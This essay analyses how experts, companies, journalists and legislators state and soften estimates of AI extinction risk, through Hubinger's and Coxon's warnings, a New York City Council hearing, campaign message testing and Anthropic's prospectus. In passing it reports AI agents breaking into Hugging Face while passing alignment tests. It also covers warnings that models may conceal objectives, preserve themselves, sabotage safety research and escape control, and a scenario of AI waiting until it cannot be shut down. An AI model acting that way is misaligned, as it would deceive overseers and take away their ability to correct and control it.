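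Hinton's percentage stayed the same while the outcome he attached to it and his expected timing changed, which shows how much a percentage without a date can leave out. In 2025 he gave 10–20% as the chance of AI taking control, according to CBS News' *“Godfather of AI” Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, and a year later he gave the same range for extinction. He told the BBC in September 2026 that he used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps ten or less, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026).

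In the same interview, Hinton said that 10% seemed a reasonable estimate, that 1% would be silly and that nobody knows how to work out the real figure. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, objected to such numbers. He called predictions that AI would soon destroy humanity irresponsible and unscientific, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, and "hurtful", according to Scribner's *Enough predictions* (2026). Hinton replied in October that he had not been predicting anything. He said he had given a number to show that something extremely serious could really happen, and compared the risk to that of a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reports both men's remarks.

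Huang is right that the 10–20% wasn't derived from data, but a subjective probability doesn't need to be. Hinton's reply undermines the figure more than Huang's objection does. If Hinton chose the number only to convey seriousness, 5% or 40% would have done just as well, and nobody should use it to decide what a safety measure is worth. Yet he could hardly call 1% silly unless he meant 10% as some kind of estimate. Perhaps he has a rough figure in mind and very little confidence in it. If so, he could give his best guess and add that the evidence is weak, as the IPCC can.

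Some of the starkest warnings that week contained no number. Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Kent's board could have used "meaningful risk" for anything from 20% to 80%. Christiano also wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die". "Expect" normally means "think more likely than not". He and Hubinger could still agree completely, even though Christiano sounds much gloomier, because Hubinger's figure also covers the chance that nobody builds superintelligence in the next ten years.

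### How the forecast changed in the retelling

Hubinger's post contained a forecast in two short sentences and an explanation in one. It was easy to look up, but journalists still altered it within days.

| Who repeated it | What they reported | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| A reporter on PBS | "We think there's a more than 10 percent chance" | One man's estimate became a shared one |
| The presenter of the same programme | Coxon said "roughly 10 percent" | The speaker changed, and a minimum became a central estimate |
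| 凤凰网, citing Business Insider | Coxon gave the figure of over 10% | The speaker changed |
| Axios | AI "could destroy humans this decade" | Ten years became about four |

The presenter's version, in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), is a small example of how people remember the number in a lower bound and forget the "more than". The reporter, Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal, later said that the researchers were "not saying it's a high probability necessarily". A one-in-ten chance is not high for rain, but it is extremely high for the death of everyone, and viewers had to decide for themselves which comparison to make.

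The Axios version came from the introduction to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, which described all three researchers' warnings together. It fits Coxon's date and perhaps Marks's "next few years", but not Hubinger's warning. The article also said that nobody was warning of an imminent threat.

Other people kept the forecast's wording but changed its meaning. The computer scientist Cal Newport, a sceptic about superintelligence, titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*. His essay described employees of an American company announcing that they were building a weapon of mass destruction, probably couldn't prevent its accidental use and had no interest in stopping. He also accused the companies of bragging. Hubinger had not said that Anthropic would refuse to stop, but he also had not said what would make it stop, so Newport could draw his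 own conclusion from the company's continued work.

Newport also had to guess which kind of AI Hubinger meant. He settled on agents, which are programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for the next step and then carry it out. He focused on a particularly risky type, with hacking tools, safeguards removed and days of running without supervision. He argued that companies could stop developing these with almost no loss of revenue. Hubinger had mentioned superintelligence, so he was probably thinking of much more capable future systems. If Hubinger had named the kind of system and how it might kill people, the two could have argued about whether Newport's remedy would work.

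### A gaffe, an advertisement or an alarm

According to Axios, most people took Hubinger's post as either a disastrous blunder or deliberate fear marketing. These readings conflict, since the company wouldn't have wanted a blunder. People who called it a blunder also assumed that a senior employee with such a belief would normally keep it quiet, which is close to what Coxon had alleged.

Others heard the statement as if Boeing's head of safety had warned about the company's next aircraft. Hinton makes the same comparison with a car, so at least one of the people giving these numbers wants the public to hear them this way. The comparison misleads about the evidence, because Boeing has decades of crash records and Hubinger has none. It also suggests that people can avoid the risk by choosing not to board.

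The alarm spread much further than earlier ones. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*). Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's timing was better, because by September most Americans opposed having a data centre near them and AI models had just hacked real companies. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. This can happen as easily with true claims as with false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right.

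### Whether fear sells shares

A warning that a product could kill everyone is also a claim that the product is very powerful. Coxon wrote that AI systems would soon "hack anything" and "revolutionize any field overnight", claims that could also serve as advertising. Anthropic's reputation for taking safety seriously was part of its commercial appeal. The company had filed for a share offering in June and, according to Nolan, hoped to list as early as mid-October at a value approaching $2 trillion.

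The warning might not even put investors off. If AI kills everyone, every other investment becomes worthless too, so a 10% chance of extinction is a poor reason to buy a different company's shares. In the other 90% of cases, the owners of such a powerful technology could become very rich.

Fear could also bring rules that suit large companies. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, calls this regulatory capture, where companies shape regulation to their own advantage. One reader of Newport's essay doubted that this would matter, because developing complex models is already so expensive that regulation would add little to the cost. Another replied that anyone with enough money can buy computer chips, but a smaller rival would also need a specialised legal department to satisfy the regulators.

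The charge doesn't fit Coxon well. He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested (became his to keep), so he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Axios' *Scoop* adds that he still owned shares in OpenAI, which was preparing its own offering. That gave him some financial interest in AI companies' value, but someone trying to raise it would be unlikely to resign, give up shares and urge other researchers to call for different conditions.

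Hubinger and Marks still worked at Anthropic and presumably stood to gain from a successful offering. But Hubinger wrote that the company had no plan for aligning superintelligence. A company advertising itself as the safest in AI would have claimed to have a plan, or at least to be making progress toward one.

These views are also older than the share offering. Hinton has given figures of 10% or more since 2023. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly severe was 5%, and 10% when the question mentioned losing control of AI. Many respondents had no AI company to promote. So people do hold such beliefs without a financial motive, though money may still affect who voices them and when.

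A sincere estimate can still be biased, since a company known for worrying about AI attracts worried people. Financial motives affect the other side as well, since Nvidia sells chips to AI companies and would lose a lot from a slowdown. If officials dismissed every forecast from someone with a stake in the outcome, they would have to ignore both Huang and Hubinger, and few people would be left to consult.

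### Coxon as a witness

The Chicago researchers asked each doctor both what they believed about a patient's prognosis and what they would tell the patient. No one has published a similar study comparing what AI companies' staff believe about extinction with what they tell the public, so the evidence is mainly testimony from people like Coxon.

In some ways he is a good witness. He worked at both companies, he was describing conversations he had heard himself, and speaking out was against his own interests. He was also restrained about his former employer, Anthropic. He told Axios that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, though he feared that it would have to.

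But Coxon didn't name anyone or quote anything. Forlini complained that his post had no documents or specific examples, and the journalist Ian Krietzberg said that it revealed no non-public information about either company's practices. Colleagues' private conversations are harder to document than a company's misconduct, and publishing them would betray a confidence. Still, readers can't tell how many people Coxon was describing.

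In Coxon's account, leaders hide their fear. But according to Gizmodo, he acknowledged that he wasn't revealing any secrets about what they believe, and he told Axios that serious leaders in the industry were "on record" about the potential for human extinction. Both can be true if leaders admit the risk in general but understate how much they fear it. Amodei's phrase "things go really, really badly" is vaguer than "AI kills everyone". He may have chosen it to sound sensible, or because he was thinking of several kinds of disaster.

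An executive can also be more frightened in private than she appears in public without softening her estimate. If she believes the risk is 2%, she can say so calmly on television and still be frightened at home, because 2% is a frightening chance of everyone dying. To show softening, Coxon would need to have heard someone give a higher probability in private than in public, such as 20% rather than 2%, and his post included no such example.

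People's private estimates may not be the accurate ones. If a high p(doom) is a way to show commitment, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, people might exaggerate to their colleagues and be more careful with journalists, which would produce the gap Coxon noticed.

Other insiders partly support Coxon's account. Axios reported that dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI sounded "increasingly spooked" in conversations with its journalists over several months. Benton called the account as a whole "broadly accurate". Hubinger and Marks confirmed that staff believe extinction is possible, but neither repeated the claim that senior people tone this belief down for the press.

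Marks's remark about seniority matters because senior employees do most of the talking to journalists and officials. If they are also the most worried, they would hide the most concern by softening what they say. The most experienced doctors in Chicago were the best forecasters and also the most likely to give patients no figure. Concern could rise with rank because senior people know more, having seen unreleased models and the companies' plans. It could also rise because the most worried people joined first and have since been promoted, in which case their seniority adds nothing to the evidence for their view.

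Coxon's testimony is fair evidence that some senior people sound calmer in public than in private. It can't show how many do, how much calmer they sound, or whether the numbers they give differ from the numbers they believe. A company could easily find out with an anonymous staff survey that asks for the probability that AI kills everyone by 2036 and, twenty questions later, what figure they would give a senator who insisted on one. Recording each person's rank would also test Marks's claim.

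### What company leaders said about slowing down

Leaders at both companies were already talking about slowing down before Coxon resigned. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies (Nolan reports more than 1,300) signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg reports that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and founders of Anthropic.

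Two days before Coxon's post, Pachocki had gone further in a blog post, calling it risky to race towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. He wanted companies to slow down voluntarily and favoured binding rules that might require all of them to do so. But he also argued that developers will need more powerful AI to make later AI safe, which is a reason to keep developing it.

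Anthropic's position on speed also seems to have changed. In 2025 Amodei was angry that critics called him a "doomer" who "wants to slow things down", according to Fortune (2025), which suggests one reason why an executive might choose mild words. Amodei already favoured strong regulation then, and in August 2026 Sacks mocked what Amodei wanted as a "DMV for AI", after the US offices that license drivers (Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, quotes a recent promise by the company to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

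Neither company stopped, though both paused some tests after their models broke into real computer systems that summer. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Axios described the companies as going "full speed ahead" while they practically begged for regulation or a global pause. Harici's *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives* reports that Coxon suggested agreements between American companies on pace, and perhaps a temporary halt to making models more capable.

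Critics can reasonably ask how anyone who believes in a 10% chance of extinction could keep building. A chief executive might think the risk is 10% if every company races, 9.9% if only hers stops, and 4% if they all slow down together. If she stopped alone, she would lose the company and barely change the risk, while a binding rule to slow every company would remove more than half of it. She would then have sincere reasons both to keep building and to ask for the rule. If she thinks her rivals are more careless, she may even expect stopping to raise the risk.

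The same reasoning is convenient for someone who wants to keep building anyway, and it depends almost entirely on the 9.9%. If the risk fell to 8% when one large company stopped, the argument would be much weaker. To judge it, an official therefore needs a leader's estimate for each of the three cases. Hubinger did not say which case his "more than 10%" was for.

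## Legislators ask how large the risk is

On 5 October 2026, less than four weeks after Evan Hubinger volunteered his estimate of the risk, the New York City Council asked AI companies for theirs. The council was considering ten bills on AI at its first hearing of all 51 members since 2022. Members heard from three former AI researchers and questioned staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

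### Estimates from former insiders

Jacob Coxon told the council it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs" on the current path, and that this "could end in human extinction". Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three" (Gioino, 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*). He meant that a group of superintelligent systems would seize control of civilisation, probably after waiting until nobody could shut them down, according to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻.

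Coxon and Turner may agree, although Coxon sounds more worried. Coxon's estimate assumes that companies continue as they are, and Turner's may not. Suppose Turner also puts the risk at 51% on the current path, but sees a one-in-three chance that governments will force a change that removes the danger. His overall figure would then be 0.67 × 0.51, or 34%. Coxon could also agree with Hubinger's "more than 10%" for extinction. If Coxon puts the chance of losing control at 55% and thinks one such case in five would kill everyone, his figure for extinction is 11%. News reports of the hearing give no time frame for either man's estimate, so a council member could not tell whether they meant the risk by 2030 or by 2100.

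Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, told the council that researchers are already poor at noticing when an AI system has the wrong goals and will soon be much worse at it. His example was a group of AI agents that broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test. The agents had "reasonable-looking scores" on alignment tests, he said, and OpenAI took days to find out what they had done. If he is right, a company could report a low risk in good faith and be badly wrong. He also feared that companies might keep control of their AI and use it to become dictators or oligarchs, an outcome that neither Coxon's figure nor Turner's covers.

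The estimates council members heard started at one in three, but these three witnesses were not a representative sample of informed opinion. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) quotes the council's speaker, Julie Menin, as pleased to have secured whistleblowers. People who leave a company over its dangers will usually give higher estimates than people who stay, and much higher ones than the superforecasters, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%.

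### The companies' answers

华尔街见闻 reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to attend only after the council threatened them with subpoenas, and that no chief executive took part. Stan (2026) reports in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* that Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI stayed away despite a subpoena, and that Menin planned to go to court over it.

Menin asked each company's representative to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, answered, "I don't know". Dwyer then said it didn't matter whether the chance of a catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". Dwyer added that companies should not train a model unless they can make "an extremely strong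 case" that people can keep it under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer repeated that the percentage didn't matter and that OpenAI's commitment to safety did.

Stan reports that staff of all four companies could not put a number on the worst case. Shane Cahill, Meta's director of AI policy and legislation, said he did not have the precise quantifiable framework in front of him, according to BKReader's *AI Could 'End in Human Extinction'*. Menin found it "troubling at best" that the companies could not quantify such serious risks.

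Menin's question was partly to blame. She may have wanted the probability of a catastrophe, but "quantify the risk in the worst case" could also mean the number of people who would die if everything went wrong, which is everyone. She didn't specify an event, a period or any assumption about what companies or governments will do. If a witness had replied "10%", the council would have been left with the same questions as Hubinger's readers.

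### Ignorance or refusal

A witness who says "I don't know" may have no estimate, or may have one and prefer not to share it, like a doctor who won't tell a patient how long she has left.

In the Chicago hospice study, many doctors gave the researchers estimates they would have withheld from their patients, which suggests that people who decline to give a forecast often have one. The comparison is imperfect because those doctors had seen many people die of the same illnesses, while a policy director may never have tried to estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster.

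Ignorance probably doesn't explain why Anthropic's witness gave no estimate, since the company's chief executive and head of alignment research had both given figures in public. The witness, Logan Graham, runs the team that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities. He could have repeated his colleagues' figures, explained that the company had no official estimate, and said whether he agreed. Perhaps he felt that he could speak only for the company. But the company still withheld useful information from the legislators, even if nobody intended it to.

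Dwyer's answer is harder to classify because it combined an admission of ignorance with a claim that the number is irrelevant. That claim is correct for some decisions. According to 华尔街见闻, one of the bills would ban the sale of AI systems in New York without an outside expert's review, and another would require an emergency stop switch, with a $25,000 fine for breaking either rule. If such rules impose little burden and would reduce the risk noticeably, they are worth having whether the risk is 1% or 20%. Dwyer's argument therefore supports passing them. It does not help with deciding on a more burdensome measure, such as a long halt to training, which might be worthwhile at 20% but not at 1%.

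The standard Dwyer proposed also needs a number. Suppose OpenAI trains ten models and makes what sounds like an extremely strong case for each, showing that the chance of losing control is only 0.1%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%, which Dwyer had just called unacceptable. OpenAI was already training a more powerful model, so a council member could have asked whether the company had made its case for that model and what probability of failure it had allowed.

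On the day of the hearing, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive thinks AI's benefits justify accepting some harm. Altman and Dwyer did not necessarily contradict each other, since a person can accept some fraud or some lost jobs and still refuse any real chance of catastrophe. But their two statements place the limit only somewhere between "some harm" and a 1% risk of disaster, and locating it would require a more exact statement.

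Cahill's reply could mean that Meta has a method for estimating the risk but he didn't have it with him, or that no such method exists. A written follow-up question would settle that. Menin hadn't asked for a precise figure, though, so a rough range would have answered the question.

A questioner can often tell whether a witness doesn't know or won't say by offering limits: "Is the chance that AI kills a million people by 2036 more than one in a thousand? Is it less than one in two?" Someone with no idea at all could not say yes to either question. Most people who know the subject could say yes to both, which would put their estimate between 0.1% and 50%. The questioner could then ask what the witness's most senior technical colleagues think. A witness who really doesn't know should be able to say so without being called flippant, since Menin's rebuke gives the next witness a reason to invent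 a number. But if a company cannot rule out a 20% chance of catastrophe from its own product, legislators have learned something important, whether the witness doesn't know or won't say.

The city's public advocate, Jumaane Williams, instead asked the companies which guardrail they would "push back the hardest" against, and why (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). His office's press release implied that lawmakers should aim for whichever rule the companies named, but a company might fight a rule that is expensive and useless. Still, the question doesn't require anyone to estimate the chance of extinction, and a company's reasons for resisting a rule are easier to check than its p(doom).

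### From "wake up" to "hoax"

Members of Congress were asking about extinction before Coxon resigned. At a House roundtable in April, Representative Eli Crane asked whether anyone on the panel believed that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us", and recommended serious federal funding for safety research, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026). Crane had asked only about what "might" be happening, which invited a vague answer. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% or at 40% could have given Atkinson's reply.

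The September warnings drew stronger language from both parties. Geo News' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Democratic Senator Mark Kelly as saying Washington "needs to wake up and take this seriously". Republican Representative Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session on AI, and Senator Ted Cruz pointed to legislation on "catastrophic risks".

The warnings may have made bills on AI risk more urgent, but most of the ideas were older. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, had already told Reuters in July that a bill he was writing with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar would address catastrophic risks. Six House members had proposed compulsory security audits the same month. California's governor signed a law on independent auditors the day after Coxon's post, too soon for the post to have caused it.

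President Trump disagreed with the warnings. When reporters asked whether he was concerned that AI could cause human extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any." *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was worried about losing to China, which he thought was about a year behind. The European Commission called for global rules before Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* reports that the Pentagon also rejected the warning. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities dismissed such concerns as fearmongering.

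Trump later called fears about AI a "hoax". In late September he signed an agreement for companies to take voluntary steps, which Izaguirre describes as largely letting them police themselves. "Hoax" implies deception, which "I'm not concerned" does not. A relative who thinks the doctor is wrong may be persuaded by better evidence, but one who thinks the doctor is lying will distrust the evidence too. Some independent experts and former government evaluators had a milder suspicion of this kind, telling the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and a chance to set their own safety terms, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

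Trump's own forecast was no more exact than the ones he rejected. He said that America would be "in a very bad position" if it did not win the AI race, but not how likely that was or how bad it would be. To weigh that danger against extinction, an official would need estimates of both. Kokotajlo told the council that he thought extinction was the worse danger, and argued that the country should not let its own companies risk everyone's lives, even if China might later do so.

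### Briefings in private

Politicians may say what their voters expect when they are on camera. Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at the campaign group ControlAI, briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians in private between late 2024 and May 2025. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* is an advocate's account of her own work, not a study. She estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes".

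When she said only that "AI poses an extinction risk", listeners asked how, and she found she lacked the authority to convince them. So she began with the 2023 extinction statement and its signatories, whose names the lawmakers recognised. When lawmakers suspected technology bosses of exaggerating to attract investment, she pointed to scientists such as Hinton, who had left Google to speak freely, and to employees who had given up shares worth millions.

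One in three of the lawmakers then publicly supported ControlAI's campaign, which acknowledged the concern about extinction and called for regulation of the most powerful AI. People had told the group at the outset that lawmakers would never sign such a strong statement. This is good evidence that an extinction warning doesn't drive all politicians away, but weaker evidence that the method works, because there was no comparison group, the lawmakers who agreed to a 45-minute meeting were probably more interested than those who didn't reply, and signing is a small commitment.

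García Martínez counts actions such as signatures and introductions because she knows that politeness proves nothing. But these actions don't show what a lawmaker understood. The 2023 statement contains no probability, so two lawmakers could leave the same briefing with very different ideas of the risk. García Martínez wants lawmakers to be able to explain the issue in their own words, which is the aim of teach-back in medicine. A briefer could easily test this by asking, "If a constituent asked how likely this is, what would you say?"

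Her approach also depends on authority. Telling a lawmaker that famous scientists are worried is truthful and quick, but it doesn't help when equally famous people, such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang, say the opposite. She does go on to explain why the experts worry, for example that developers train AI systems without fully understanding how they work. One lawmaker told her that if a system posed unacceptable risks, the company's board would stop it. A list of signatories would not have corrected that belief, and she learned of it only because the lawmaker mentioned it.

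Another briefer, who meets ministerial advisers and senior civil servants in Europe, thinks wording hardly matters yet. In an online discussion, they guessed that about 2% of the policymakers they meet have heard enough about extinction risk to have an opinion, 10% have heard mostly dismissals, and 88% have never discussed it. These are one advocate's impressions, and Coxon's post has probably lowered the 88% figure. But the arithmetic behind the argument is sound. If a third of briefed officials become supporters, briefing 100 produces about 33. Better wording that persuades half of them would raise that to 50, while briefing another 100 with the old wording would raise it to about 67.

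### The case for talking about jobs and children

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) advise campaigners not to lead with extinction. They work for campaigning and policy organisations and want stronger regulation, but unlike the two briefers, they tested their advice on a sample of the public.

In October 2025 the researchers surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages at random and picked the strongest and weakest as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person saw each message about three times (15 × 4 ÷ 18). The researchers scored the messages by how often people picked them as strongest or weakest. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by children.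 Existential risk came last overall, and its best rank in any age group was fourth of the six themes, among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages against each other, so one theme has to come last even if all six persuade people. The result doesn't show that warnings of extinction discourage anyone or have no effect. The ranking also depends on how the messages are worded. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the ranking of the whole mental health theme, and with only three messages on extinction, a poor one could have done the same there. People were also predicting what would influence them, and they may have been wrong. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own jobs with politics, often thinking it was up to them to retrain.

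An average can also hide a message's strong effect on a small group. Trippenbach and colleagues write that people who work on AI safety, apparently including themselves, were "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". They think such people are unusual, which may be true. But a campaign seeking a few thousand determined volunteers needs a different message from one seeking millions of signatures.

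Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction warnings might fail: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they inferred these reasons from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence about AI. Most patients with advanced cancer say they want to know how long they have, which should make us doubt the first reason, at least in its strong form. But patients have a doctor to talk to and decisions to make, while a voter who reads that AI may kill everyone often has neither.

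Search data provide some further support. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 statement. News of teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots led to a surge of searches about AI and suicide, and to some searches about regulation. The researchers note that searches are volatile and don't measure lasting support.

Less than a year after their survey, Coxon's warning spread around the world and led senators to demand action. This is evidence against the idea that extinction warnings cannot get attention. It doesn't refute the rest of their argument, because AI agents had just broken into real computer systems, which gave people a concrete example of what Coxon feared. No one yet knows whether the attention will last, either. García Martínez's results also don't refute that argument, because a lawmaker with 45 minutes to ask questions is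 in a very different position from someone comparing single sentences in a survey.

### When choosing the persuasive risk is honest

Campaigners can talk about AI's harms to jobs or children without deceiving anyone. These harms are real, many campaigners care about them, and nobody can mention every danger at once. Similarly, if a patient asks whether they will get home, a doctor may sensibly begin with that question.

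A speaker who mainly fears extinction but leaves it out because it doesn't persuade is softening by omission. Everything the speaker says about jobs may be accurate, but listeners will reasonably assume that they have heard the speaker's main reason for wanting a new law, and they will underestimate how dangerous the speaker thinks AI is.

It can also change what legislators decide. Suppose a legislator can pass only one of two equally expensive measures, and the speaker believes there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would cause a loss of 1,000 units. Testing before release would cut that risk by a tenth.

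| Measure | Saving from less harm to children | Expected saving from less catastrophic risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age limits on chatbots | 3 units | 0 units | 3 units |
| Testing before release | 1 unit | 10 units | 11 units |

If a speaker wants testing but hides the best argument for it and talks only about risks to children, the legislator will choose age limits instead.

Trippenbach and colleagues recognize this danger. They hope that concern about everyday harms will lead to testing, audits and liability rules that also reduce catastrophic risk, but they call this spillover "contingent" and warn that campaigns may stall at measures like age restrictions. They propose that campaigners link each everyday harm to the need for wider rules. This would be more honest and more effective if campaigners also said what the wider rules are for.

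Part of their advice risks exaggerating the danger. They point out that people judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example, so a vivid story of a child's suicide may make such deaths seem more common than they are. They regard these stories as useful "regardless of how common they may be". A campaigner who tells a true story because they expect it to mislead people about frequency is exaggerating. Including the best available estimate of how often such deaths happen would fix this, though it might make the story less effective.

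How much a speaker can leave out also depends on the audience. A leaflet about chatbots and children needn't cover all of AI's dangers, but a witness whom a legislator has asked about the worst case can't leave it out. At the New York hearing, company staff also told members how AI was already improving people's lives, which may well be true but didn't answer Menin's question.

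## Anthropic's prospectus and the companies' own risk reports

Anthropic's witness gave the New York City Council no figure for the risk of catastrophe. Three weeks later, on 26 October 2026, the company made public its prospectus, the document that US law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. The prospectus had to describe the risk of catastrophe, and investors could sue if the description misled them. AI companies also describe catastrophic risk in reports on their own models, but those reports have a different purpose and use different words.

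### What Anthropic told investors

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages are warnings. Anthropic warned investors about competition, regulation and the economy, as most companies do, but added that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company wrote that "concerns have been raised" by people inside and outside it about AI that lacks appropriate safeguards, rather than presenting this as its own forecast. An investor can't tell from this who at Anthropic is concerned, or whether its leaders agree with them. Limiting the concern to AI without appropriate safeguards also makes the danger sound avoidable. Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic concedes that its own safeguards are incomplete and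 "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Readers have to put the two passages together to see that the safeguards needed to avoid the danger are not fully in place.

Anthropic was more specific about how AI could cause harm. An AI system might act harmfully on its own because its goals differ from people's, someone specified its objective badly, or it tries to preserve itself. People might also misuse AI, and Anthropic's best models can already give meaningful help to someone seeking biological or chemical weapons.

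The most unusual warning is about Anthropic's use of its own models, which write a large and growing share of its code and do more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that research or plant flaws in the training of the next model, which might then escape the company's control. The models have also become better at concealing their objectives, and Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports a further warning that models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place.

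These explanations would have helped Cal Newport, who had to guess what kind of AI Evan Hubinger was afraid of. But the passages that ABC News and Nolan quote contain no probability. Their claim that advanced systems "could" pose an existential risk is true whether the chance is 0.01% or 25%.

Nolan didn't find the warnings surprising, because Anthropic has often spoken about such risks. For example, she reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, although his 25% figure also covered bad outcomes short of extinction. A chief executive must sign the registration statement, which contains the prospectus, so Amodei signed a vaguer description of the danger than the one he had given in interviews.

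### Why the list is long and has no odds

A risk factor is a reason why an investment might lose money. In Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asks companies to discuss the material factors that make their shares speculative or risky. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. Even a small chance of human extinction could therefore be material. A company's lawyers have to consider a risk's probability when they decide whether to include it, but the rule doesn't require the company to publish that probability.

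Liability encourages companies to disclose as many risks as possible. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact that it needed. The company can be liable even if the mistake was honest. If a company warns of 200 dangers and only one happens, the 199 unneeded warnings cost it almost nothing compared with the billions it could have lost by omitting the other one.

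The same law makes it legally risky for a company to give a number. If Anthropic wrote that the chance of a catastrophe was 2% and one then occurred, shareholders would search its emails for anyone who had said 10%. If it wrote only that a catastrophe "could" occur, they could not easily prove the statement false. A 1995 law protects many company forecasts from lawsuits, but not forecasts made in an initial public offering.

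As a result, investors get a long list with little indication of which dangers are likely. Nolan's selection of the most striking ones includes rogue AI models, a dispute with the Pentagon and damage to Amodei's reputation, all described as things that "could" hurt the company. A cautious list can still show how likely each risk is. Medicine leaflets in the European Union, for example, group side effects by frequency, from "very common" (at least one user in ten) to "very rare" (fewer than one in 10,000). A 10% risk of extinction would count as "very common" on that scale but "very unlikely" on the one that climate scientists use. Anthropic would have to publish a judgement, because it can't count these events the way drug companies count side effects.

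Securities law discourages companies from softening a risk by describing something that has already happened as something that might happen, since this can mislead investors. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had warned of possible security problems without disclosing one it had already found. The law may be why Anthropic stated that its safeguards had already failed and could fail again.

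### Harm to shareholders and harm to everyone else

Journalists had wondered how lawyers would describe the risk of extinction in the prospectus. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor". The website The State of AI predicted in September that Anthropic would describe the danger as regulatory exposure, reputational harm and legal liability, because securities law is written on the assumption that the worst outcome is financial.

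The prediction was half right. Anthropic did mention risks to humanity, but in a section about events that could damage its "reputation and brand, business, financial condition, and results of operations". It also warned that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, which matters to shareholders because the company might have to pay. But the people an incident would harm want to know how likely it is and what anyone is doing to prevent it.

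A prospectus exists to help people decide whether to buy shares. An electricity company that owns a nuclear reactor tells investors what an accident would cost the business, and nobody expects its prospectus to replace a safety inspection. This is a good defence of Anthropic's prospectus as long as another document tells the public about the danger from AI.

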